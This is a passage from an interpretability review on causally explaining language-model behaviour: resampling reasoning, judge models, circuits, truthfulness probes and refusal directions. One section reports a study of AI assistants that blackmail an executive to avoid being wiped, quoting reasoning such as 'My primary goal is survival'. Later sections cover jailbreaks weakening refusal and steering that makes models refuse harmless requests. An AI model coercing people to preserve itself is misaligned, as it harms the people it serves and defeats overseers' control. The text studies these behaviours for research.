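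These interventions measured changes in other features, not in the words of the reply. Like DeltaTrace, the graph also holds the original reply's tokens fixed. A feature for repetitive text could be active partly because the model has already written repetitive text. That would help explain why the repetition continued, but not why it started.

Averaging also discards the order of the activations, and even a decisive token in a 250-token turn contributes only 1/250 of the average. In terms of proportionality, averaging puts all sets of activations with the same mean into one class, whether or not they have the same effect on what the model writes. We would need further experiments to show that such a class has a definite effect.

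### Resampling the rest of the reply

To explain how often a model refuses or threatens someone, researchers need to generate many replies. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They kept the chain up to a chosen sentence, let the model write the rest 100 times and compared the outcomes with and without that sentence.

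Their main case is a scenario in which an AI email assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four open models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. Some of these contained sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", and they wanted to know whether such sentences helped cause the blackmail.

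They first replaced each sentence with one of a different meaning and measured the KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. Every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. However, this measure is flawed because a model can write the same idea again later. The researchers therefore counted how many rounds of resampling it took before an idea stopped reappearing, and measured its effect using only continuations without it.

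Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence produced a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, 0.002 would be roughly the difference between 50 and 53 per cent. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. The comparison itself may partly cause that result, since a continuation in which no plan to blackmail appears is unlikely to end in blackmail. This selection would tend to exaggerate an idea's importance, so it does not explain why the effect of self-preservation was small. Macar and colleagues present the small effect as a null result about the text, and accept that the models' internal states may differ from what they write.

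The choice of replacement text affects the result, much as the choice of alternative prompt does in patching. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences fit the surrounding text less well, and models often continued as if they were absent.

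Resampling can reveal causes that work by changing the earlier tokens of a reply. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favoured answer B. They chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied a growing part of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish it 100 times. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint had apparently biased many small steps. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction, 30 per cent less often when the prompt included a hint.

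Other answers form more suddenly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the model's answer after each reasoning step and found that the answer often settled in a single step. Later steps left the probability of the final answer unchanged, so they are part of the stored reply but don't explain which answer it reached.

Macar and colleagues use KL divergence when there are several kinds of outcome, but it does not show whether a sentence made a particular outcome more or less likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a signed change instead. The importance of a reasoning step $a$ after the text $s$ is

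$$A(s,a) = P(\text{class} \mid s, a) - P(\text{class} \mid s)$$

The second term averages over everything the model might have written next, so the step is compared with the model's typical behaviour. In one solution to a geometry problem, two sentences began by suggesting that there might be a mistake. One had no effect on the final answer, while the other raised the probability of that answer from 52 to 94 per cent. A step that the solution logically requires can still score zero if the model would nearly always have written some version of it.

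Small effects are hard to detect this way. With 100 samples, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), Bigelow and colleagues showed that much of the apparent variation from token to token is sampling noise. Du and colleagues count a step as consequential only if they are 95 per cent confident that it changes the rate by more than 10 points. In one set of solutions by a small model, 1.8 per cent of steps qualified.

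Resampling identifies which text caused an outcome, but not which internal variables did. To find those, researchers can combine it with internal interventions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes adding a direction to the residual stream at every token while the model writes, then sorting the finished replies by kind. The model always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has only one reply at a given steering strength. The rate for a kind of reply is therefore the share of prompts that produce it, not the probability that a single prompt will. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use scores for sampled replies to learn which changes to a model's weights are responsible for a behaviour.

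### The judge defines the class

Nobody can read every sampled reply, so researchers usually have another language model sort them. If this judge gives reply $y$ the label $\ell$ with probability $J(\ell \mid y)$, an intervention that puts the model in internal state $h$ gives the label the probability

$$P(\ell \mid do(h)) = \sum_y J(\ell \mid y)\, P(y \mid do(h))$$

Like any other coarser description, a judge can merge causes but not split them. Which causes it merges depends on its rule.

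Macar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, sort replies into six categories: acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. A reply counts as explicit blackmail if the assistant clearly states that it will expose the secret, and as a veiled threat if it only hints at this. Telling Kyle's wife about the affair counts as whistleblowing. These distinctions are sensible, but other researchers could reasonably define the categories differently.

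Suppose an intervention changes the replies as follows:

| | Explicit blackmail | Veiled threats | Professional appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| After | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The same replies give different results depending on how the behaviour is measured. If only explicit blackmail counts, the intervention halves the behaviour. If veiled threats count too, the rate is 70 per cent before and after, so the intervention has no effect. The KL divergence over the three categories is 0.12, which shows that the replies have changed but not whether the model has become less threatening.

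Du and colleagues still have to choose which class of replies to count, though they don't have to judge tone. They can count replies with the correct answer or replies with the same answer as the original. If the original answer was wrong, a step that made it more likely has a positive effect when they count matching answers, but may have a negative effect when they count correct ones. Counting matching answers helps explain why the model gave the answer it did, while counting correct answers helps show what improved or hurt its accuracy.

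A judge can also apply its rule unreliably. If it identifies refusals mainly by stock phrases, an intervention that changes only the wording will seem to change the refusal rate. The format of the judge's answer can matter too, as Der and colleagues found when they compared lists of features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the turn-averaged features 83 per cent of the time when it wrote its whole answer, but only 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers supplied the beginning. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the figure rose from 63 to 83 per cent.

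## Explaining correct answers

Someone can tell whether a reply contains a threat by reading it, but judging whether an answer is correct also takes knowledge of the world. In March 2019 Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan, and in September 2022 it changed the name back. Suppose a language model finished training in 2018 and always answers "Astana" when asked for the capital of Kazakhstan. Its answer was correct in 2018, wrong in 2020 and correct again in 2023, although the model performed the same computation every time.

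### What the world contributes

If $h$ is the model's internal state, $w$ is the state of the world and $T(q,w)$ is the set of correct answers to question $q$ in that world, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid do(h), w) = \sum_{y \in T(q,w)} P(y \mid do(h))$$

While the question and the world stay fixed, this is an ordinary grouping of outputs into right and wrong. When the world changes, so does the grouping. Here is an invented example with two internal states:

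| Internal state | Chance of a correct answer while the name is Astana | Chance of a correct answer while the name is Nur-Sultan |
|---|---|---|
| Favours "Astana" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Favours "Nur-Sultan" | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Neither internal state has a definite effect on correctness, because the probability of a correct answer also depends on the date. Even a complete record of the activations would not determine it. The fitting cause is a relation between the model and the world: whether the name the model favours matches the city's current name. The probability of a correct answer is 0.90 if the names match and 0.05 if they don't. Someone who pooled equal numbers of tests from both periods would find that each internal state gave correct answers 47.5 per cent of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the internal state made no difference.

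Philosophers call cases like this wide causation, which is also the title of a 1997 paper by Yablo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a person waving to a friend. Neural states explain the arm's movement. On the wide view, a thought about that particular friend explains a different effect, the greeting, and the thought is about the friend partly because of the two people's past contact. The main objection is that distant facts seem to make no causal difference. A convincing counterfeit dollar works in a vending machine as well as a real one, so the dollar's origin seems not to matter.

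This objection has less force when the effect is a correct answer. The model's internal state explains why it said "Astana", but not why that answer was right. The renaming made it right without having to change the model's activations, because the model was going to give that answer anyway. Similarly, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, even if he is on the other side of the world. And if the effect is paying for the drink, a real dollar can produce it but the counterfeit cannot.

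*The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* (Yablo, 2000), which reuses parts of the 1997 paper, describes a contestant who wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He would still have won if the questions had been different, or if the facts had been different and his beliefs had changed to match. His particular beliefs, such as that salty snacks make people thirsty, and the facts that make them true are therefore more specific than the win requires, just as scarlet was more specific than Sophie's peck required.

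Yablo also distinguishes matching the world from tracking it. Someone who sees a ball is more likely to catch it than someone who only has an accurate impression of where it is now, because the person who sees it will stay accurate as it moves. The model that finished training in 2018 matched the world for a while but could not track it, whereas a model that reads the current name from a search result in its prompt can. Yablo uses examples like the ball to defend a bolder claim, that states which depend on a person's surroundings can cause even behaviour that we describe without mentioning the surroundings, such as reaching out a hand. We don't need that claim here, because the effect we are explaining, a correct answer, already involves the surroundings.

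Correctness can therefore have a purely internal cause only if something else settles what the right answer is. A researcher can settle it by fixing the question and the date, but then "answers correctly" just means "says Astana". The prompt can also settle it. The answer to "226 − 68 =" is 158 in any year, so one internal process could reliably produce the right token for each of many such prompts.

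Correct answers may not all come from one process. Yablo borrows W. V. Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. The brain states that could count as this desire are too varied for any manageable anatomical description. Similarly, the internal states that lead a model to correct answers might have nothing else in common.

### One circuit for two tasks

The usual methods for finding circuits cannot reveal such variety because they always return a single circuit. They score every connection on each prompt, average the scores over all the prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested what happens when the prompts require different mechanisms.

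One of their tasks was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which a prompt might state that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then ask what box D contains. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition prompts, entity-binding prompts and an equal mixture of the two, and kept 5 per cent of the model's connections each time. Their measure of faithfulness subtracts a baseline:

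$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection disabled. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model, 0 if it matches the disabled one, and below 0 if it does worse than the disabled one.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
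|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's prompts, yet the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on both tasks as the specialised circuits do. This is because the search mostly combined two mechanisms instead of finding one that served both tasks. Of the connections in the mixture's circuit, 28 per cent appear in both specialised circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks, in two more models and with two other search methods.

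A researcher who had started with the mixture and named the behaviour "answering correctly" would have had a faithful circuit and no sign that it contained two mechanisms. In terms of proportionality, the mixed circuit is enough for correct answers on both tasks, but no single prompt requires all of it. Faithfulness tests only whether a circuit is enough. Keeping a circuit small helps remove unnecessary parts, but a part that half the prompts need will still be kept when its effect is averaged over all of them.

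### Variants of one task

Addition and finding things in boxes are clearly different tasks, but prompts that look like the same task may also depend on different mechanisms, which would be more worrying. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: addition, entity binding, choosing the right name in sentences about Mary and John, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants differ in complexity (two people or three), syntax (such as the order of the names) or the kind of words they use (real names or "Person X").

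For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant that differed in only one respect. They counted a failure to transfer when the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs:

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
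| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of different mechanisms, since neither circuit accounts for the model's answers on the other variant. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. One variant's mechanism may contain the other's, as it would if the model added three numbers using everything it uses to add two, plus something more. Or the two mechanisms might overlap only in part.

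The differences can be large in entity binding. When a prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to retrieve the right object from the list. The circuit for the first object scores 0.93 when the prompt asks about that object and 0.27 when it asks about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions share between 60 and 76 per cent of their combined connections, while those for the first and last positions share 41 per cent. This looks more like a gradual change along the list than a switch between two separate mechanisms.

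The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. They also depend on what counts as the same task. In one variant, "John gave a drink to" becomes "John was given a drink by". The right answer is still "Mary", but Mary is now the giver instead of the recipient. Someone could reasonably call this a new task with the same answer, which would make a difference in circuits less surprising.

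### Grouping prompts by how the model processes them

Rai and colleagues group similar prompts before the search to avoid averaging over different mechanisms. They score every connection separately for each prompt and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score. This gives each prompt a list of which connections mattered, with about ten thousand entries for GPT-2 Small and about a million for Llama. They compress each list to 20 numbers, group the prompts with a standard clustering algorithm and run the ordinary circuit search on each group.

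The algorithm divided a mixture of name prompts and sequence prompts for GPT-2 into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from the sequence groups worked well on sequences but hardly at all on names, and the reverse was true of the circuits from the name groups. When the researchers divided the prompts at random instead, the resulting circuits worked on both tasks.

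The method was less successful within a task. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, the clusters mostly kept the two variants apart. But different circuits clearly accounted for different variants in only four of those pairs, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. On the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

Rai and colleagues treat each group of prompts as a hypothesis about a mechanism, and their results support this caution. The seven groups of GPT-2 prompts do not show that GPT-2 has seven mechanisms. Prompts with letters in place of names ended up in two groups, and only one of the two resulting circuits worked best on such prompts. For the tests within a task, they set the number of groups themselves because the automatic choice produced too many. The lists of important connections could also be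 inaccurate because the scoring method is approximate.

This step divides the model's processing more finely than the effect alone requires. Suppose one internal state during an addition prompt and another during an entity-binding prompt each give a 0.95 chance of a correct answer. If "correct" is the whole effect, the rule from causal feature learning puts both states in one class. But saying that the model was in a state that favours the right answer explains very little. The finer groups help when we ask how the model gets a certain kind of question right, or whether it will also get a new kind right. As with the two name orders in GPT-2 Small, the explanandum has to include the range of prompts.

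### Answers that add up from many parts

Several mechanisms can also contribute to a single answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied calculations such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these MLP layers are enough for most of this performance.

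Most of these neurons follow simple numerical rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range, including "163" as well as "158". Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and together the neurons give "158" the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues defined types of rule by inspecting the neurons, then used an algorithm to match neurons to types, which classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons. They describe the collection as a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm for subtraction nor a memorised table of answers.

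They tested this account in two ways. First, they disabled all the neurons of one type. On prompts that fit that type's rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. Second, for each prompt, they disabled neurons from several of the types that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons from types that did not apply. Each rule therefore contributes a little, and the others partly make up for its loss.

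The model uses the same neurons when it makes mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, but that these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Total support for the right answer could therefore be a general cause of correctness in arithmetic. However, it isn't a purely internal variable. Inside the model, a total favouring 158 is the same kind of state as one favouring 168, so calculating support for the right answer requires knowing that 226 − 68 is 158.

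Factual recall also works by addition. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is.
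- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs also promote many answers of the right type.

Subject heads add their facts even when the question is about something else. One of them promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Most of the contributions would not produce the right answer alone, but they overlap on it, as in this invented example with only four possible tokens:

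| Heads included | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" | "France" | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| Both | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

The middle columns are logits. The subject heads alone give "Italy" the same logit as "Rome", and the relation heads alone give it the same logit as the other countries. The subject heads therefore fully explain why the model said "Italy" rather than "Spain", and the relation heads fully explain why it said "Italy" rather than "Rome". We need both to explain why the model was correct.

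Rai and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. However, dividing prompts into groups would not separate mechanisms that all contribute to the same prompt. Even a circuit that is correct for every prompt in a task might contain several independent routes to the answer.

Models do seem to solve some tasks with a single step-by-step process. *A Implies B* (2024) gives models small logic problems, with rules such as "A or B implies C" and facts such as "A is true". In each of three models, one set of attention heads finds the relevant rule, another moves it to where the answer begins, a third processes the facts and a fourth chooses the answer. The process is similar but not identical across the models, and the largest also has heads for logical operators. This is a good example of a general mechanism for one kind of correct answer, but it may not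 extend to problems phrased differently, because all the problems follow the same template.

Multiple-choice questions, the subject of *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), add a step between knowing an answer and giving it. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, with Sydney as option A and Canberra as option B. A model that knows the capital and connects it to its letter will answer "B", but so will a model that always answers "B". If the options swap places, the second model will be wrong. A model could also know that the answer is Canberra and still choose the wrong letter. An experiment that patches between the two orders would find the components that connect cities to letters but miss those that favour Canberra, which do the same thing in both runs. "Picks the right letter" and "knows the answer" are therefore different behaviours to explain, even on questions where they always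 occur together.

### The case for a general variable

These mechanisms differ, but they could still share a higher-level cause. A model might have one internal variable for whether a statement is true, or for how likely it is to answer correctly, that affects its answers to all kinds of questions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier evidence for this. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models broadly represent how uncertain they are about their own knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used activations to identify a model's false statements with nearly perfect accuracy, and Li and colleagues (2023) added truth-related directions to a model to make it more honest.

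The Astana example shows a limit on what any such probe can detect. If a model processes the sentence "The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana", its activations are the same in 2018 and 2020, so a probe must classify the sentence as true in both years or false in both. At best, it detects whether the sentence agrees with what the model learned in training. Such a probe could still be very useful, since most facts change slowly and a model's errors often have other causes.

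A probe that works on one kind of question may also depend on something specific to that kind. It could detect whether the numbers are small in questions about sums, or whether the country is famous in questions about capitals. Both properties would predict correct answers, but neither would be a general variable for correctness. To show that a general variable exists, a researcher would need to train a probe on one kind of question, test it on another, and show that changing the variable changes the model's accuracy on both.

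Galeone and colleagues studied a narrower variable, whether a model recognises what it is being asked about. They gave Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two sets perfectly. One attention head also distinguished well-known real things from obscure ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the model represents degrees of familiarity. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

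The researchers wanted to know whether the direction that detects an invented thing also makes the model decline to answer. They built a detection direction in two ways. The first subtracted the average activation on real things from the average on invented ones. The second used the matrix that turns activations into logits to contrast cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, such as "The". They built the direction for declining from the same matrix, by contrasting openings such as "No" and "cannot" with openings such as "Yes".

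They compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. The direction for declining had a cosine of −0.06 with the direction from the averages and 0.12 with the direction from opening words, the latter being an angle of about 83 degrees. This slight alignment with the direction from opening words may come partly from the choice of words, since both lists of favoured openings include "I" and both lists of contrasting ones include "The".

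Interventions give more direct evidence about causes than angles do. Adding the direction from the averages made the model decline less often, even though this direction detects invented things perfectly. Removing the detection component from the final layer left the model's next token for the Norlandia question essentially unchanged. Strengthening a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to 88 per cent of the invented things and none of the real ones did not change how often the model declined. Recognition can therefore be read from the activations, but along these directions it does not control the answer, like the word in Millière and Buckner's pond.

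Adding the detection direction from opening words reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent without making the model decline any of the 50 real questions, so "failed control" is too strong a description. However, this direction also promotes words like "Unfortunately", so it is not purely a detector. The direction for declining was only a moderate detector. Given one invented and one real thing, it would rank them correctly about 70 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

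Galeone and colleagues then combined the two by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the direction for declining:

$$d_{\text{rot}} = \cos 15^\circ \, d_{\text{det}} + \sin 15^\circ \, d_{\text{ref}\perp}$$

where $d_{\text{det}}$ is the detection direction from opening words and $d_{\text{ref}\perp}$ is the part of the other direction that is perpendicular to it. They tested this on 115 new questions:

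| Questions | Result measured | No intervention | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | Declines | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible but invented facts | Declines | 13% | 60% |
| Easy real facts | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure real facts | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| Real names that sound invented | Correct | 60% | 60% |

The intervention clearly helped, but the rotation may not have contributed. The test on new questions compared the rotated direction only with no intervention. In a smaller test with 20 invented things, the model declined 18 times with the rotated direction and 17 times with the original one, a difference too small to show that the rotation mattered.

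The angle also fails to predict behaviour. The cosine for the directions from opening words was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four chat models that Galeone and colleagues compared, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct declined every question about an invented thing, and the Gemma models usually made up an answer. Information about what is real must reach Llama's decision to decline by some route that these directions do not capture. Gemma's output style is another reason not to rely on the angle. One direction both detected and controlled whether the model put code-formatting marks around its output, but a detector built from average activations was nearly perpendicular to that direction too.

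A similar gap appears in what models write. *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, includes 1,000 cases with a flaw such as a hidden common cause. The paper reports that five models identified the flaw in 77 to 91 per cent of cases, but in roughly half of all cases their final answer did not take it into account. Llama 3.3 70B identified the most flaws, at 91.2 per cent, but it both identified the flaw and answered appropriately in only 41.7 per cent of cases. These figures do not reveal the internal cause, but they show why a highly accurate probe for whether a model has noticed a flaw could still predict its final answers poorly.

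## Explaining refusals

A chat assistant may refuse to write a threatening letter, transcribe a recording that nobody attached, or answer a question that makes no sense. Most research on why models refuse covers only harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) concluded from such requests that refusal depends on one direction in the residual stream. Other researchers have since studied what this direction represents and whether it also explains other kinds of refusal.

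### One direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). For each model they used 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a computer virus, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for a Memorial Day speech. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the instruction and the reply, averaged it over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

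$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each layer and token position gave a different candidate for $r$. To choose one, they needed a quick measure of refusal, so they added up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a model's refusals:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p(t)$$

For the Gemma and Llama models, the set $R$ contained only the token "I", as in "I cannot". The researchers chose a candidate direction largely by how much intervening on it changed the score computed from $R$. They left out the layers closest to the output, where a direction might merely control the word "I".

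They then tested the chosen direction on whole replies, using two other measures. One counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The other is a classifier that judges whether the reply is safe. The two measures can give different results. When one model was asked to prove that the Earth is flat, it began "I'm happy to help!" and then explained that the Earth is round. That reply is safe but contains no refusal phrase. Another reply opened with a refusal phrase but went on to give harmful advice.

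Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues therefore call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. They had selected it by its effect on the first token, so its effect on whole replies is good evidence that it controls more than the opening word.

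It is less clear what the direction represents. The harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones in both harmfulness and refusal, so the subtraction cannot separate the two. A set of toxic prompts that all mention a demographic group has the same problem. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction to one model's activations during a request for the benefits of yoga, the model declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It may have refused because it treated the request as dangerous. The researchers accept that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

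The direction also affects more than refusal. Removing it made little difference to most tests of general ability, but all 13 models became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of those questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models tend to refuse.

### Recognising harm without refusing

To separate harm from refusal, we need cases where they come apart. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They compared the activations on these unusual cases with the activations on refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token before the reply:

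| Unusual case | At the end of the request, most like | Just before the reply, most like |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the request group by whether it is harmful, while those just before the reply group by whether the model refuses it. This suggests that the model first represents whether a request is harmful and then, a few tokens later, determines whether to refuse.

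Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell from the refusal rate whether the two directions have different roles. They therefore appended a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

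The change to "Certainly" is more convincing than the unchanged "No". A direction that only promoted negative or apologetic words would not have produced "Certainly", but one that promotes refusal words might also promote "No", regardless of how it affected the model's assessment of the request. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may not produce refusal in that sense, and may work in a "more shallow" way by eliciting the tokens that models have learned to use when refusing.

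If recognised harm and refusal are separate variables, then recognised harm is not proportional to refusal. It is neither sufficient nor necessary, because models accept some requests that they register as harmful and refuse some that they register as harmless. A variable closer to the reply better explains whether the model refuses. Recognised harm is still a cause in many cases, and it better explains why the model treats a request for a threatening letter differently from a request for a birthday card.

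Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. They propose using the harmfulness signal to detect such requests. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and describes training that ties them together so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

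Harm is only one reason to decline. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 sets of prompts for which a model should not simply comply. Six sets involve safety or content policy, including crime, hate speech and professional advice that a model is not qualified to give. Four have other problems:

- *humanizing* requests treat the model as a person, for example by asking about its childhood;
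- *unsupported* requests need an ability that the model lacks, such as hearing a recording;
- *incomplete* requests leave out necessary information;
- *indeterminate* requests have no definite answer.

The last set comes from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. The researchers used the open models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

They computed one direction per set by subtracting the average activation on benign prompts from the average on the prompts in that set. Repeating this with different prompts of the same kind gave nearly the same direction, with cosines of about 0.96 or more. In Gemma, the directions for different kinds of prompts typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech were much closer, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. The directions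 for safety kinds were mostly more similar to one another than to those for the other four kinds.

The directions for two kinds of refusal can have a cosine of 0.5 even if the two kinds have nothing in common, although we would expect only about 0.02 from random directions. All the directions except the one for XSTest start from the average of the same benign prompts. Suppose the averages for benign, humanizing and crime prompts formed an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the benign corner would then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5, even though humanizing prompts would be no closer to crime prompts than to benign ones.

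The directions could also reflect the prompts' subjects. Joad and colleagues found that every set covered many subjects, and all 11 included politics and law. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the subject, then recomputed the direction and added it to Gemma. When they rewrote harmful requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited its limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting other kinds of prompt as harmful requests raised refusals that cited safety from 26 to between 30 and 33. The rewriting had no clear effect in two of the six versions of the experiment. The reason for refusing therefore influences the direction, but the evidence is uneven.

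Another of their comparisons in Gemma is hard to reconcile with the table above. They subtracted the average activation on accepted harmless prompts from the average on refused harmless ones, so that only the model's behaviour differed. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual "refusal direction", which contrasts refused harmful prompts with accepted harmless ones. If activations just before the reply grouped mainly by behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues found in other models, the two directions should have been much more alike. The direction for refused harmless prompts was less stable than the others, and Gemma may differ from the models in the earlier study. Even so, much of the usual "refusal direction" in Gemma seems to concern harmful content.

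### The same refusal rate in different words

Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions while each model answered the same 200 prompts. Half were prompts that the model should refuse and half were benign. Without intervention, the model refused half of each group. A classifier, WildGuard, labelled which replies were refusals. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of both groups. Llama and Qwen refused at least 85 per cent with ten of the directions. Adding the remaining direction, for incomplete requests, produced refusal rates of 65 to 70 per cent in Llama and no increase in Qwen.

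Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, because directions that are far apart have nearly the same effect on the refusal rate. Their effects are most similar when the additions are so strong that the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 47 per cent of the benign prompts with the direction for incomplete requests, 66 per cent with the one for humanizing requests and 100 per cent with the one for crime. All three directions can therefore cause refusal, but some must be added more strongly than others to have the same effect.

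They also differ in the reasons that the refusals give. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for humanizing requests produced a reply that it was "not capable of stealing money". The direction for incomplete requests led it to say that it did not understand, while one from harmful requests led it to say that stealing is illegal and immoral. A language model classified 25 replies for each direction by the reason they gave. The most common type and its share were:

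| Direction added | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Unsupported | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Incomplete | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Crime | Safety, 88% | Safety, 92% | Safety, 100% |

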